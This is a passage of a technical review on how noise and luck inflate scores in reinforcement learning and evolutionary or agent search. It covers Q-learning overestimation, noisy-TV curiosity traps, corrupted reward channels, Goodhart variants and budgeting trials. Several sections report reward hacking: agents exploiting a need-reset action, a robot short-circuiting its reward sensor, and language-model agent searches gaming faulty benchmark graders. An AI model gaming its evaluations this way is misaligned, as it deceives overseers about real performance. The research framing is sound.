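An evolutionary search picks the highest of many noisy scores once per generation. At every time step, many reinforcement learning algorithms also take the highest of several noisy estimates, and they use it to calculate the next estimate. The winner's curse can therefore build up while a single controller is still learning.

### The bias of the maximum in Q-learning

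Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. It estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, multiplying them by γ for each step of delay. When an action brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

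r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′.

Suppose s′ offers ten actions, all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.54, just like the highest of ten noisy scores. With a discount factor of 0.9, this makes the target 1.4 too high on average.

The bias grows as the algorithm passes values back from state to state. Suppose a long chain of states has no rewards, and each state offers ten actions that all lead to the next one. If the estimates in one state are too high by b on average, the highest of them is too high by b + 1.54 on average, and the previous state's estimates become too high by 0.9 times that amount. Starting from unbiased estimates at the end of the chain, the bias is 1.4 one step back, 2.6 two steps back and 9.0 ten steps back.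 It levels off at about 13.9, where b = 0.9 × (b + 1.54). With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would level off at about 152.

The chain is a worst case, because its actions are all equally good and the random errors never shrink. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate of n equally good actions is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For ten actions and errors with a standard deviation of 1, this bias is 1.42, close to the result for normal errors. It disappears if the error ranges of the best and second-best actions do not overlap. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more bias in navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places, than in games with few good moves.

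The errors Thrun and Schwartz studied came from neural networks and other methods that estimate values for states the agent has not visited, so the bias can arise even with perfect sensors. Adding the same amount to every value would do no harm, because the agent only compares them. But far from a goal, the correct values of neighbouring states are nearly equal, and a small, uneven bias can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions per state and a reward of 1 at the end, they calculated that ε must stay below 0.0094. In their simulations, a robot had to steer around an obstacle to a goal, and even their best method failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98. One of the weaker methods often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no robot could earn more than 1.

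Noisy rewards cause the same bias. In roulette, a one-dollar bet loses about 5 cents on average, so the best action is to leave. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt (2010) gave a Q-learning agent 170 different bets and the option of leaving. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action, the agent valued all of the bets at more than $22. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, it still valued them at more than $9. Q-learning with a lookup table eventually reaches the correct values under suitable conditions, but this agent would have preferred betting to leaving for a very long time.

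### Separate estimates for choosing and valuing

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates that learn from different experiences. To update the first set, the algorithm finds the action that this set rates highest in the next state, but uses the second set's value for it. The second set is updated the other way round. An action may be rated highest because the first set overestimates it, but the second set's errors are independent, so its value for that action is not inflated. In the roulette experiment, the estimates converged much faster than those of ordinary Q-learning.

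A drawback of the double estimate is that it can be too low. On average, it equals the true value of the chosen action, which is below the true maximum whenever the first set might choose the wrong action.

Other methods use the lowest of two or more estimates. In actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Clipped double Q-learning trains two critics and uses the lower of their values for the chosen action. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then the highest of these across actions.

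The biases are easy to compare if there are two sets of estimates, all with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1:

| Method | Ten actions, all worth 0 (correct answer 0) | Two actions, worth 1 and 0 (correct answer 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate in one set | 1.54 | 1.20 |
| One set chooses, the other values | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| One set chooses, the lower value counts | −0.05 | 0.42 |
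| Lower value for each action, then the highest | 0.67 | 0.56 |

None of these methods is best in every situation. When all the actions are equally good, the double estimate is exactly right because every choice has the same value. When one action is better, all three alternatives to the plain maximum underestimate it. The two sets also have to share the data. If each learns from half of it, their errors are √2 times as large, and the 0.76 in the table falls to 0.69. In a small example, *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) improved performance by doubling the learning step and averaging the two sets.

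An agent tends to correct an overestimate when it tries the overvalued action and receives less reward than expected. It rarely tries an undervalued action, so it may never collect the data that would correct an underestimate. The experiments in *Maxmin Q-learning* confirm that replacing overestimation with underestimation is not always desirable. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) found that, in a simple model with approximation errors, the updates in both double and clipped double Q-learning left several sets of values almost unchanged, so learning might settle on a wrong one. The estimator in *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) has a bias between those of the single and double estimators, and can remove the bias completely only if a parameter is set correctly.

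### The noisy television

Some agents receive rewards for noise itself. When a task rarely gives any reward, as in a large maze with a reward only at the exit, a designer may add an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own experience. One common type, called curiosity, rewards the agent for errors in predicting its next observation. This leads the agent to seek out unfamiliar places. As its predictions in a place improve, the reward there fades and the agent moves on.

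A reward for prediction error does not fade if the observation is random. Suppose a sensor reading varies around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reward is the squared prediction error. Even a perfect model can only predict the average, so the agent receives an average reward of 0.2² = 0.04 per step for as long as it observes the sensor. Now suppose a new room gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, and the reward halves on each later visit. The room's total reward is at most 2, which the agent would get from the sensor in about 50 steps. Equal noise everywhere would add the same reward everywhere, so noise draws the agent only to places or actions that are noisier than others.

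In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this with a simulated television. They had not seen the problem when they trained curious agents on dozens of video games, so they built an environment to provoke it. The agent started in a nine-room maze, in the room furthest from the goal. It never found the goal without curiosity, but with curiosity it usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, perhaps because it still offered a reward of its own.

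### Remedies for the noisy television

The oldest remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward learning progress, the reduction in prediction error over time. Random readings allow no progress, so they should soon stop producing reward. Another remedy is to predict only what matters to the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in the wind, which stay unpredictable but have no effect on the agent. It trained a network to infer the agent's action from two successive observations, and measured prediction errors only in the features this network used. Such features exclude the leaves, but they may still include a television that responds to the agent's remote control.

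*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) trains the agent to imitate the output of a fixed random network for each observation, rather than to predict the future. The agent's errors shrink as observations become familiar. This helps if noise makes the next observation unpredictable but the same observations recur. If every noisy observation is new, the errors remain. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates how much of the prediction error is irreducible and subtracts it.

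Hou, An and Du still called robust exploration near a noisy television an open problem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025). Their version of learning progress trains a second network to predict how large the first model's error was before its latest update, and pays the agent when the current error is smaller. In one test, the agent drove a simulated car whose position and speed it could observe. An extra action froze the car and replaced these readings with random numbers. The results show the share of possible combinations of position and speed that the agent visited, averaged over five runs:

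| Source of the intrinsic reward | Without the noise action | With the noise action |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in features related to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress lost the least, but it started below the best methods. With noise, its lead over disagreement is smaller than the spread between its own runs. The last row is an example of the remote-control problem, because the agent itself triggers the noise.

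Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, got a worse result for a simpler version of learning progress. Their agent moved around a grid where half of the cells each showed a fixed picture of 200 black or white pixels, and the other half showed a new random picture at every visit. They measured how well the agent's model predicted the fixed pictures after 35,000 steps. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended with an error of 7.11. Predicting a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would give an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07, so this agent had learned nothing useful about the fixed pictures. Rewarding the improvement from a single update, the simpler version of learning progress, gave an error of 2.94, worse than the 2.35 of an agent that moved at random.

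Bhaskara and Wang's own method trains a second network to estimate the lowest error the model can reach for each cell, and rewards the agent only for error above that. It reached 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent given the true noise level. Random network distillation ended at 2.22 with the agent's position as input and at 6.84 with the picture. The grid had no obstacles, which makes random movement unusually effective, and the method has not yet been tested in complex environments.

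Some intrinsic rewards favour noise even when the agent understands it perfectly, so more accurate models will not always solve the problem. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or keep a colourful random display running. The agent already knows the display's probabilities, so watching it teaches the agent nothing. They proved that rewards for surprise and for influence over future observations favour the display, as does a reward for rarely seen observations if the run is long enough. But if the number of possible worlds is finite, an undiscounted reward for the total information gained about them always favours better exploration.

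### Noisy observations and noisy rewards

A policy can learn to compensate for noisy observations by combining several readings, since it receives a new one at every step. Averaging only helps while the measured quantity changes slowly. Suppose a reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 units, and the true value rises by 1 unit per step. The average of the last four readings has a random error of 3 units and lags by 1.5, for a typical total error of 3.4. The average of the last ten has a random error of 1.9 but lags by 4.5, for a total of 4.9. A policy with memory can also estimate how fast the value is changing and correct for the lag, but that estimate is noisy too.

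Averaging cannot remove an error that all the readings share, and it does not help the agent identify which of several similar objects to follow. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) tests the second problem with moving distractors that resemble the target, and their number can increase while the task stays the same.

A policy does not need the reward in order to act, so noise in the reward matters only during learning, when the algorithm averages it over many trials. If the errors have mean zero whatever the agent does, the expected reward of every policy is unchanged and the best policy stays the best. Learning still takes longer, and methods that use a maximum can overestimate values, as in roulette. If the average error depends on behaviour, averaging preserves the bias and learning can favour the wrong policy.

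Language-model training offers a simple case of both. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic verifier checks each answer and pays 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Let ρ₀ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and ρ₁ the share of correct answers it rejects. A model that answers correctly with probability p then receives an average reward of

p × (1 − ρ₁) + (1 − p) × ρ₀ = ρ₀ + p × (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

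With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, increasing p from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the average reward only from 0.52 to 0.66. The better model still scores higher, which is always true if both error rates are constant and add up to less than 1. Subtracting ρ₀ from each reward and dividing by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ restores the correct average but also increases the random variation, by a factor of five when both error rates are 0.4.

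Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same two error rates and derive two corrections. Both improved the models' reasoning with artificial and real verifier errors, and one was more stable when errors were frequent. In practice the error rates are unknown, so they added an appeals step that estimates how often the verifier rejects correct answers. The corrections assume constant error rates, which is a strong assumption. If a verifier accepts nearly all wrong answers written in a certain style, a model can raise its reward by adopting that style, and a correction based on the average error rate will not prevent this.

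### A search over rewards

An experimenter can search for the reward that trains a controller instead of searching for the controller itself. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, did this for agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward gave the agent needs that four kinds of event could satisfy: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. For each need, three numbers set its importance, how much an event relieved it and how quickly it returned. The agent earned intrinsic reward when its total need fell, in addition to the reward for completing the task.

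Two methods each tried 120 candidates. Random search drew them all independently, while CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, concentrated later candidates around earlier successes. To score a candidate, Metoyer trained three agents from scratch on each of two tasks and averaged their success rates over the whole of training. He then re-evaluated the best three candidates from each method with ten new agents per task:

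| Method | Candidate | Search score | Re-evaluated score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

The winner's curse predicts that all six should fall. The effect may have been weaker in random search than in CMA-ES, because random search's candidates varied widely while CMA-ES's later candidates had become more alike, which lowers the reliability of their scores. That could explain a smaller fall but not a rise. Metoyer suggests that the new random seeds, which determine the layouts and the agents' starting networks, may have played a part, and that differences between processors added noise. He tested neither explanation. Slightly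 easier seeds combined with the winner's curse would fit the pattern, since luck would have inflated the CMA-ES finalists' original scores more.

Chance may also have contributed. The spread between agents in the final evaluation suggests that the change in a finalist's score has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so chance alone could explain the two smaller rises. The final evaluation trained 20 more agents per task with the best re-evaluated candidate from each method. Averaged over the two tasks, candidate 113 scored 0.59 and candidate 57 scored 0.58, so the apparent advantage of random search disappeared.

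On a third task, which the search had not used, candidate 113 did better, scoring 0.46 against 0.30. Agents with only the task reward scored 0.004, and agents with a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand scored 0.77. Metoyer's reward was given only for exploring, picking up a key and opening the locked door.

Metoyer then trained new agents with candidate 113 on one of the original tasks and gave them an extra action that reset all four needs to zero. Each reset counted as satisfying the needs and earned the corresponding reward. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with only the task reward. All 20 agents had learned the task without the reset action, but only four did with it. Metoyer had predicted the drop before running the test because a reset at the first step would give an agent 0.64, the most intrinsic reward it could earn in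 an episode.

Near the end of training, the agents used reset in 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random. The collapse may have occurred because a single early reset collects nearly all the available intrinsic reward, leaving little to guide the agent towards the key and the door. More training runs during the search could not have revealed this weakness, because the agents had no reset action then.

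## How exploiting noise differs from gaming a proxy objective

The reset action let Metoyer's agents earn reward without getting any closer to the door. Their reward was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the experimenter wanted. People usually call such failures Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Choosing a controller that scored well by luck requires a different remedy, though it may look like the same failure because a noisy score is also a proxy, in this case for true performance.

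### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise.
- Extremal: selection leads to unusual cases in which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
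- Causal: the person who uses the proxy intervenes in a way that changes the relationship. A teacher who alters the marks on a test does not make anyone learn more.
- Adversarial: someone else with different goals exploits the choice of proxy. In a story that may not be true, the British in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Selecting a controller for its lucky score is a case of regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of this effect, a goal plus a normally distributed error, is also the model behind the winner's curse. They call the effect unavoidable, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat, with the advice "just use Bayes". Both are right, because shrinkage corrects the winner's estimated performance but does not lead to a better choice if all scores are equally noisy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that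 when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting harder can even do harm.

But regressional Goodhart covers more than random measurement error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Some tall players are bad at basketball, and measuring their height again would give the same result, so it would not correct the error.

Noise dependence is mostly a form of extremal Goodhart. A simulator without sensor noise may be good enough for ordinary controllers, but selection then finds one for which the missing noise matters, such as the controller that always turned exactly ninety degrees. The extremal label fits less well when a controller fails because the robot later works in a different room. The change of room breaks the relationship between simulated fitness and real performance, however weak the selection was.

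Exploiting the measuring channel is the hardest case to classify. The evolved radio raised its frequency reading without oscillating, much as the teacher raises marks without teaching. However, Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal kind for interventions by the person who uses the proxy, and the adversarial kind for agents with goals of their own. Neither fits here, because an evolutionary search only selects and the radio's ten transistors have no goals. The closest match is what they call an ignored additional cause, something that affects the proxy but not the goal, which here was the radio signals from nearby computers. They treat such cases as regressional or extremal, depending on how the additional cause varies.

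A reinforcement learning agent is closer to the adversarial kind, because its training rewards it for raising the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned reward, uses a stricter definition that requires the model to actively manipulate the proxy. According to the paper, the models in its experiments were probably not capable of that, and causal failures would probably look much like regressional ones in the data. In a causal failure, for example, if longer answers tend to be better only because they contain more information, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

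The four kinds describe how a proxy fails, but they do not tell an experimenter whether more trials would help.

### Running the same controller again

A more practical test is to run the same controller repeatedly under the same conditions. Luck averages out, whereas a controller that games the proxy gets the inflated score every time. For the hypothetical light-seeker with a spurious fitness of 0.25, repeated trials would remove only the 0.05 that came from luck.

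A good controller and one that games its score both score well every time, so repeating the evaluation can't distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a better measure of performance.

The repeated trials must also redraw everything that varied by chance, including the test questions in experiments like Hu and Tang's.

A rare exploit can look like luck. If a faulty tracker adds 50 points in one trial in a thousand, regardless of which robot is being tested, a controller that benefits is just lucky. But if one controller's fast spins trigger the same 50-point error in one trial in twenty, they raise its expected score by 2.5 points. A single repeat trial would miss this exploit 95% of the time.

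### Controllers that seek out noise

A controller that moves to places with noisier readings can be gaming its score or relying on luck, depending on how the score uses those readings.

If the fitness formula gives a higher score for noise, the controller is gaming the proxy. The robot parked in the badly lit corner gets about the same false distance in every trial, although the individual errors are random. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar fault in a wind gauge that gives readings that are too low when the wind exceeds its design limit. They class this as extremal Goodhart because the relationship between the reading and the wind changes at that limit.

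If the errors cancel on average, noisy places only make scores more variable. Suppose every controller in a large population has a true performance of 10. Half of them work in a noisy place, where scores have a standard deviation of 3, and the rest work in a quieter place, where the standard deviation is 1. If the search keeps the top 10%, more than 97% of the survivors will come from the noisy half. The survivors score 14.2 on average, but only 10 when the experimenter runs them again. Their offspring inherit the tendency to work in the noisy place, so some of them will also get very high scores by luck. An experimenter could detect this tendency by comparing how much each controller's score varies between trials.

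A noise-dependent controller, such as the light-seeker that needed doubled noise, can pass both repeated trials and a check with a perfect instrument.

### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled gaming in a setting where the rewards contain no random noise. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

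observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The observed reward there is always 1, whatever the true reward, so the robot learns nothing new from further visits. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

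Their first theorem assumes that any combination of true rewards and corruption is possible. Every world then has a mirror world in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function makes the observed rewards identical. An agent cannot distinguish these worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. The robot, for example, cannot determine whether the reward for showering is false and the reward for baking cakes is real, or the other way round. Whatever an agent does, its true rewards average 0.5 per step across the two worlds. No agent's worst-case regret can therefore be less than half that of the worst possible agent.

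Unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards, so Everitt and colleagues limited the number of corrupt states to q. They also made the environment easy by letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and by making high rewards common. They proved that even then, an agent that maximises observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do equally badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. These worst-case results do not show how often corruption ruins learning in practice.

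If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards as long as each one is visible either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct. With one corrupt state, three observations are enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it can't check the reward from elsewhere.

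Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the agent careful human evaluations in a laboratory known to be safe, or stories about what people value, which it could hear in many places. Watching a person act helps less, because it mainly reveals the value of nearby states. In a search over controllers, an independent instrument could play this role, as the oscilloscope did for the radio. However, the model assumes that the agent always knows its own state. Everitt and colleagues left open the case of hidden or misreported states, which includes robots with noisy sensors.

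If no second view is available, the agent can choose at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, a method called quantilisation. In the same easy environments, with at most 0.1% of states corrupt, the average regret is at most about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with one corrupt square, which gave a false reward of 1, and four squares with a true reward of 0.9. Ordinary Q-learning ended with an average observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilisation with a threshold of 0.8 had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77, though this varied widely between runs. With only one good square, the true reward fell to 0.05.

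Quantilisation therefore works only if good solutions outnumber corrupt ones. An evolutionary search may not preserve that majority, because it copies high scorers and can quickly make a rare exploit common.

### A study with both effects

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, found both luck and gaming in language-model agents improved by search. They ran 1,030 searches using seven methods and six models. Each search kept the model fixed and changed the material around it, such as its instructions, its notes on earlier tasks or the program that runs it. The agents did household tasks in a text-based world, edited spreadsheets, answered questions about US Treasury documents and worked at a command line in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench.

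Zeng and colleagues define an evaluation's resolution as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that searches in which models propose changes stall because they cannot identify the good ones, rather than because the models fail to propose them.

On Terminal-Bench, repeated scores of the same agent had a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. Separate runs of the same method also produced agents of different quality. In nine papers on such methods, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the 171 results included an estimate of variance. Detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench with 80% probability would take about 23 runs per method. With one run each, the truly best of four methods came first 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

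### Gains that disappeared on re-evaluation

Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated every version of the agent from some of their Terminal-Bench searches to find out how much of the recorded progress was luck. They used two models and two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite (which edits a page of written advice), with eight runs for each combination. During the search, each version attempted 18 validation tasks once, and the recorded gains grew to between 6.9 and 9.0 points. When the same versions attempted the same tasks eight more times, the gains were between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Each task was worth 5.6 points, so the recorded gains amounted to fewer than two extra tasks solved.

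A separate test of selection used 100 pieces of advice on 11 tasks. Comparing two pieces of advice by a single attempt with each identified the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The selection rules of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, which used two attempts, were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt did no better.

With so few attempts, one would expect a result near 50%. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with one piece of advice and 50% with another. After one attempt with each, the better advice wins in 30% of cases, loses in 20% and ties in the rest. Breaking the ties at random gives an accuracy of 55%. With 16 attempts each, the accuracy would be about 72%. A robot's score often carries more information than a pass or a fail, so an experimenter may learn more from one trial.

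Zeng and colleagues' evidence that good candidates existed comes from another 100 pieces of advice, with 16 attempts on each of ten tasks. The best piece for each task had an estimated success rate of 61.8% on average. The same calculation gave 58.4% for simulated pools in which all the pieces were equally good, so about 3.4 points reflect real differences.

They also point to one piece that scored 8.3 points above the average across all ten tasks, but this is weaker evidence. An average over 160 attempts can have a standard error of almost 4 points, so luck alone could put the best of 100 equally good candidates up to 10 points ahead. The real differences seem to be small, so a model that proposed larger improvements would probably help as much as better selection.

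### Gains that came from shortcuts

Some searches recorded gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large to be luck. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on twelve benchmarks. For most of them, they wrote a single rule that seemed to explain the gain and added it to the original agent. They then corrected the scoring where they had found a fault and scored the same agents again. These are some of the gains, in points, for the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

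| Benchmark | Fault in the scoring | After the search | With one rule | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Every formula counts as an empty cell | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Only a bare whole number counts | +39.5 | +57.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option is correct whenever it appears | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA (Treasury documents) | The instruction to give a bare value is missing | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
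| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | Correct answers in other words count as wrong | +6.7 | +12.6 | +5.5 |
| HoVer (fact checking) | None found | +9.4 | +3.8 | – |

Across 27 model-benchmark pairs that gained more than 3 points, the single rule, usually one sentence long, recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Fixing the scoring cut the median gain from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

The repair is the stronger evidence of gaming, because a single sentence can also bring a real improvement. On a benchmark that tests whether a model keeps users' details private, the rule was to replace those details with placeholders, which is exactly the task. Some gains also remained after the repair. On HotpotQA, the evolved agents had become better at finding the right articles. On a few benchmarks, the repaired starting score left little room for improvement, but on OfficeQA it left 35 to 39 points and the evolved agents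 still gained almost nothing.

A gain can be spurious because the starting score was too low, even when the final score is almost right. On SpreadsheetBench, another model, GPT-5.4 nano, rose from 33.5 to 64.6 under the faulty scoring, but only from 58.0 to 64.7 under the repaired scoring. The faulty grader ignored correct formulas, and the search raised the score by switching to plain numbers. On LiveMathematicianBench, by contrast, the final score overstated the models' mathematical ability, because the evolved advice steered them towards the option that was always correct when it appeared.

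### Less noise helps shortcuts too

In another experiment with SkillOpt-Lite, averaging 16 attempts per validation task instead of using one raised the average final test score over 16 runs from 61.4% to 64.4%. With single attempts, the search stalled within four rounds because it locked in to a lucky score.

Noise can also hide shortcuts. Under the faulty spreadsheet grader, writing numbers instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano discovered it. Under the repaired grader, it still raised scores by about 6 points, because the program that recalculated the spreadsheets could not handle some formulas. That gain amounted to only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and 2 of 12 newly evolved agents kept the shortcut.

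Suppose one candidate is truly 3 points better than the current agent, while another performs no better than the current agent but uses a shortcut that adds 6 points to its score. If the difference between the candidates' scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the second candidate scores higher 62% of the time. Running sixteen times as many trials reduces that standard deviation to 2.5 points and raises the figure to 88%. Without the shortcut, the same extra trials would raise the better candidate's chance of beating the current agent by the same amount. It therefore makes sense to look for faults in the scoring before running more trials.

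## Repeating evaluations and searching with uncertain rankings

Once the scoring is sound, the obvious way to reduce the effect of luck is to run more trials per controller. But each repeat uses a trial that could have tested another controller or gone towards another generation.

### Dividing a fixed number of trials

Suppose an experimenter can afford 400 trials and wants to pick one controller. The candidates' true performances have a standard deviation of s = 1, and the noise in a single trial has a standard deviation of e = 2. If N candidates get n trials each, the noise in each average has a variance of e²/n, and the earlier formula for the winner's expected true advantage becomes

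k(N) × s²/√(s² + e²/n)

where k(N) is again the average of the largest of N standard normal draws.

| Candidates | Trials each | k(N) | Reliability | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.97 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 8 | 2.25 | 0.67 | 1.84 |
| 25 | 16 | 1.97 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.54 | 0.91 | 1.47 |

With s = 1, the true advantage is k(N) times the square root of the reliability. Going from 100 candidates to 50 lowers k(N) by 10% but raises the square root of the reliability by 15%. Going from 50 to 25 lowers k(N) by 13% and raises the square root of the reliability by only 10%, so the best choice is around 50. Any number from 25 to 100 gives an advantage within 5% of the maximum, so a rough estimate of the noise is good enough. With much less noise, such as e = 0.5, testing all 400 candidates once would be best.

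Dividing the trials unevenly does better still. Giving 200 candidates one trial each, and then the best 25 another eight each, also takes 400 trials but yields a true advantage of about 2.2. Successive halving extends this idea by testing all the candidates briefly, dropping the worse half, giving the rest more trials, and repeating until one is left.

### Why a long search may prefer single trials

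An evolutionary search doesn't have to find the best controller in one step. Suppose it makes 20 altered copies of the current controller in each generation and continues from the copy with the highest score. The copies' true performances again have a standard deviation of 1, and the whole search has 1,600 trials. The last two columns show the total change in true performance, depending on how good the copies are on average:

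| Trials per copy | Generations | Copies average as good as the parent | Copies average 1 point worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | +66.8 | −13.2 |
| 4 | 20 | +26.4 | +6.4 |
| 16 | 5 | +8.4 | +3.4 |

If alterations do no harm on average, single trials are clearly best, because running n trials per copy increases the gain per generation by a factor of less than √n but divides the number of generations by n. Single trials are no longer best if most alterations are harmful, because selection then has to make up for the average loss before the search can progress, which happens with four trials per copy but not with one.

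Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, describe this as a trade-off between depth (the number of generations) and fidelity (the accuracy of each ranking). They point out that the most important decisions concern candidates near the selection cut-off, which usually differ very little. The number of trials needed to rank two candidates grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. With e = 2, ranking two controllers correctly 95% of the time takes 22 trials each if they differ by 1 point, and 87 each if they differ by half a point. As a population converges, the differences shrink and accurate rankings require more trials.

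A search can also use few trials while it runs and save the rest for choosing the final candidate. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, using scaffolds, the programs that coordinate a language model's calls and tools. On two benchmarks, searches that scored candidates on a random subset of the questions produced candidates nearly as good as those from searches that used every question. When searches had no scores, their candidates hardly improved.

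Their own method scores the first ten candidates on all 300 questions and later ones on only 60, then uses successive halving to choose a winner. It reached higher average performance than full evaluation in most settings, with about half as many question runs, although each setting had only three searches. The extra runs at the end are still part of selection, so estimating the winner's performance also requires held-out trials.

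### Racing with confidence bounds

Equal repeats waste trials on controllers that are obviously bad. A race gives further trials only to those whose ranking is still in doubt. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel added races to CMA-ES, which draws λ candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them and moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best μ. It also adjusts the distribution's width and shape. The race has to identify the best μ candidates, but it doesn't need their exact scores:

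1. Every candidate gets one trial.
2. In each further round, every undecided candidate gets another trial, and the program recalculates its average score and a confidence interval around it.
3. A candidate is in if the bottom of its interval lies above the top of at least λ − μ other intervals.
4. A candidate is out if the top of its interval lies below the bottom of at least μ other intervals.
5. The race ends when μ candidates are in or when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. In the latter case, the highest averages fill the remaining places.

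The limit starts at three trials per candidate. It rises by half after an undecided race, up to a maximum of 50, and falls by a third after a decided one.

One version of the race uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval of

average ± R × √(ln(2m/δ)/(2t))

after t trials. R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, m is the number of intervals the race may calculate, and δ is the accepted risk that any of them is wrong. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the controller's expected score stays the same, and that the experimenter knows the limits of the score. It does not assume a normal distribution.

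This generality makes the intervals wide. With five candidates, scores from 0 to 1, a limit of 50 trials and δ = 0.05, the interval after 50 trials is still ±0.30, so the race can separate two controllers only if their averages differ by more than 0.6. Before the 17th trial, the intervals are so wide that no result could separate two controllers. In the first few generations, such a race therefore only gives every candidate a slowly growing number of trials.

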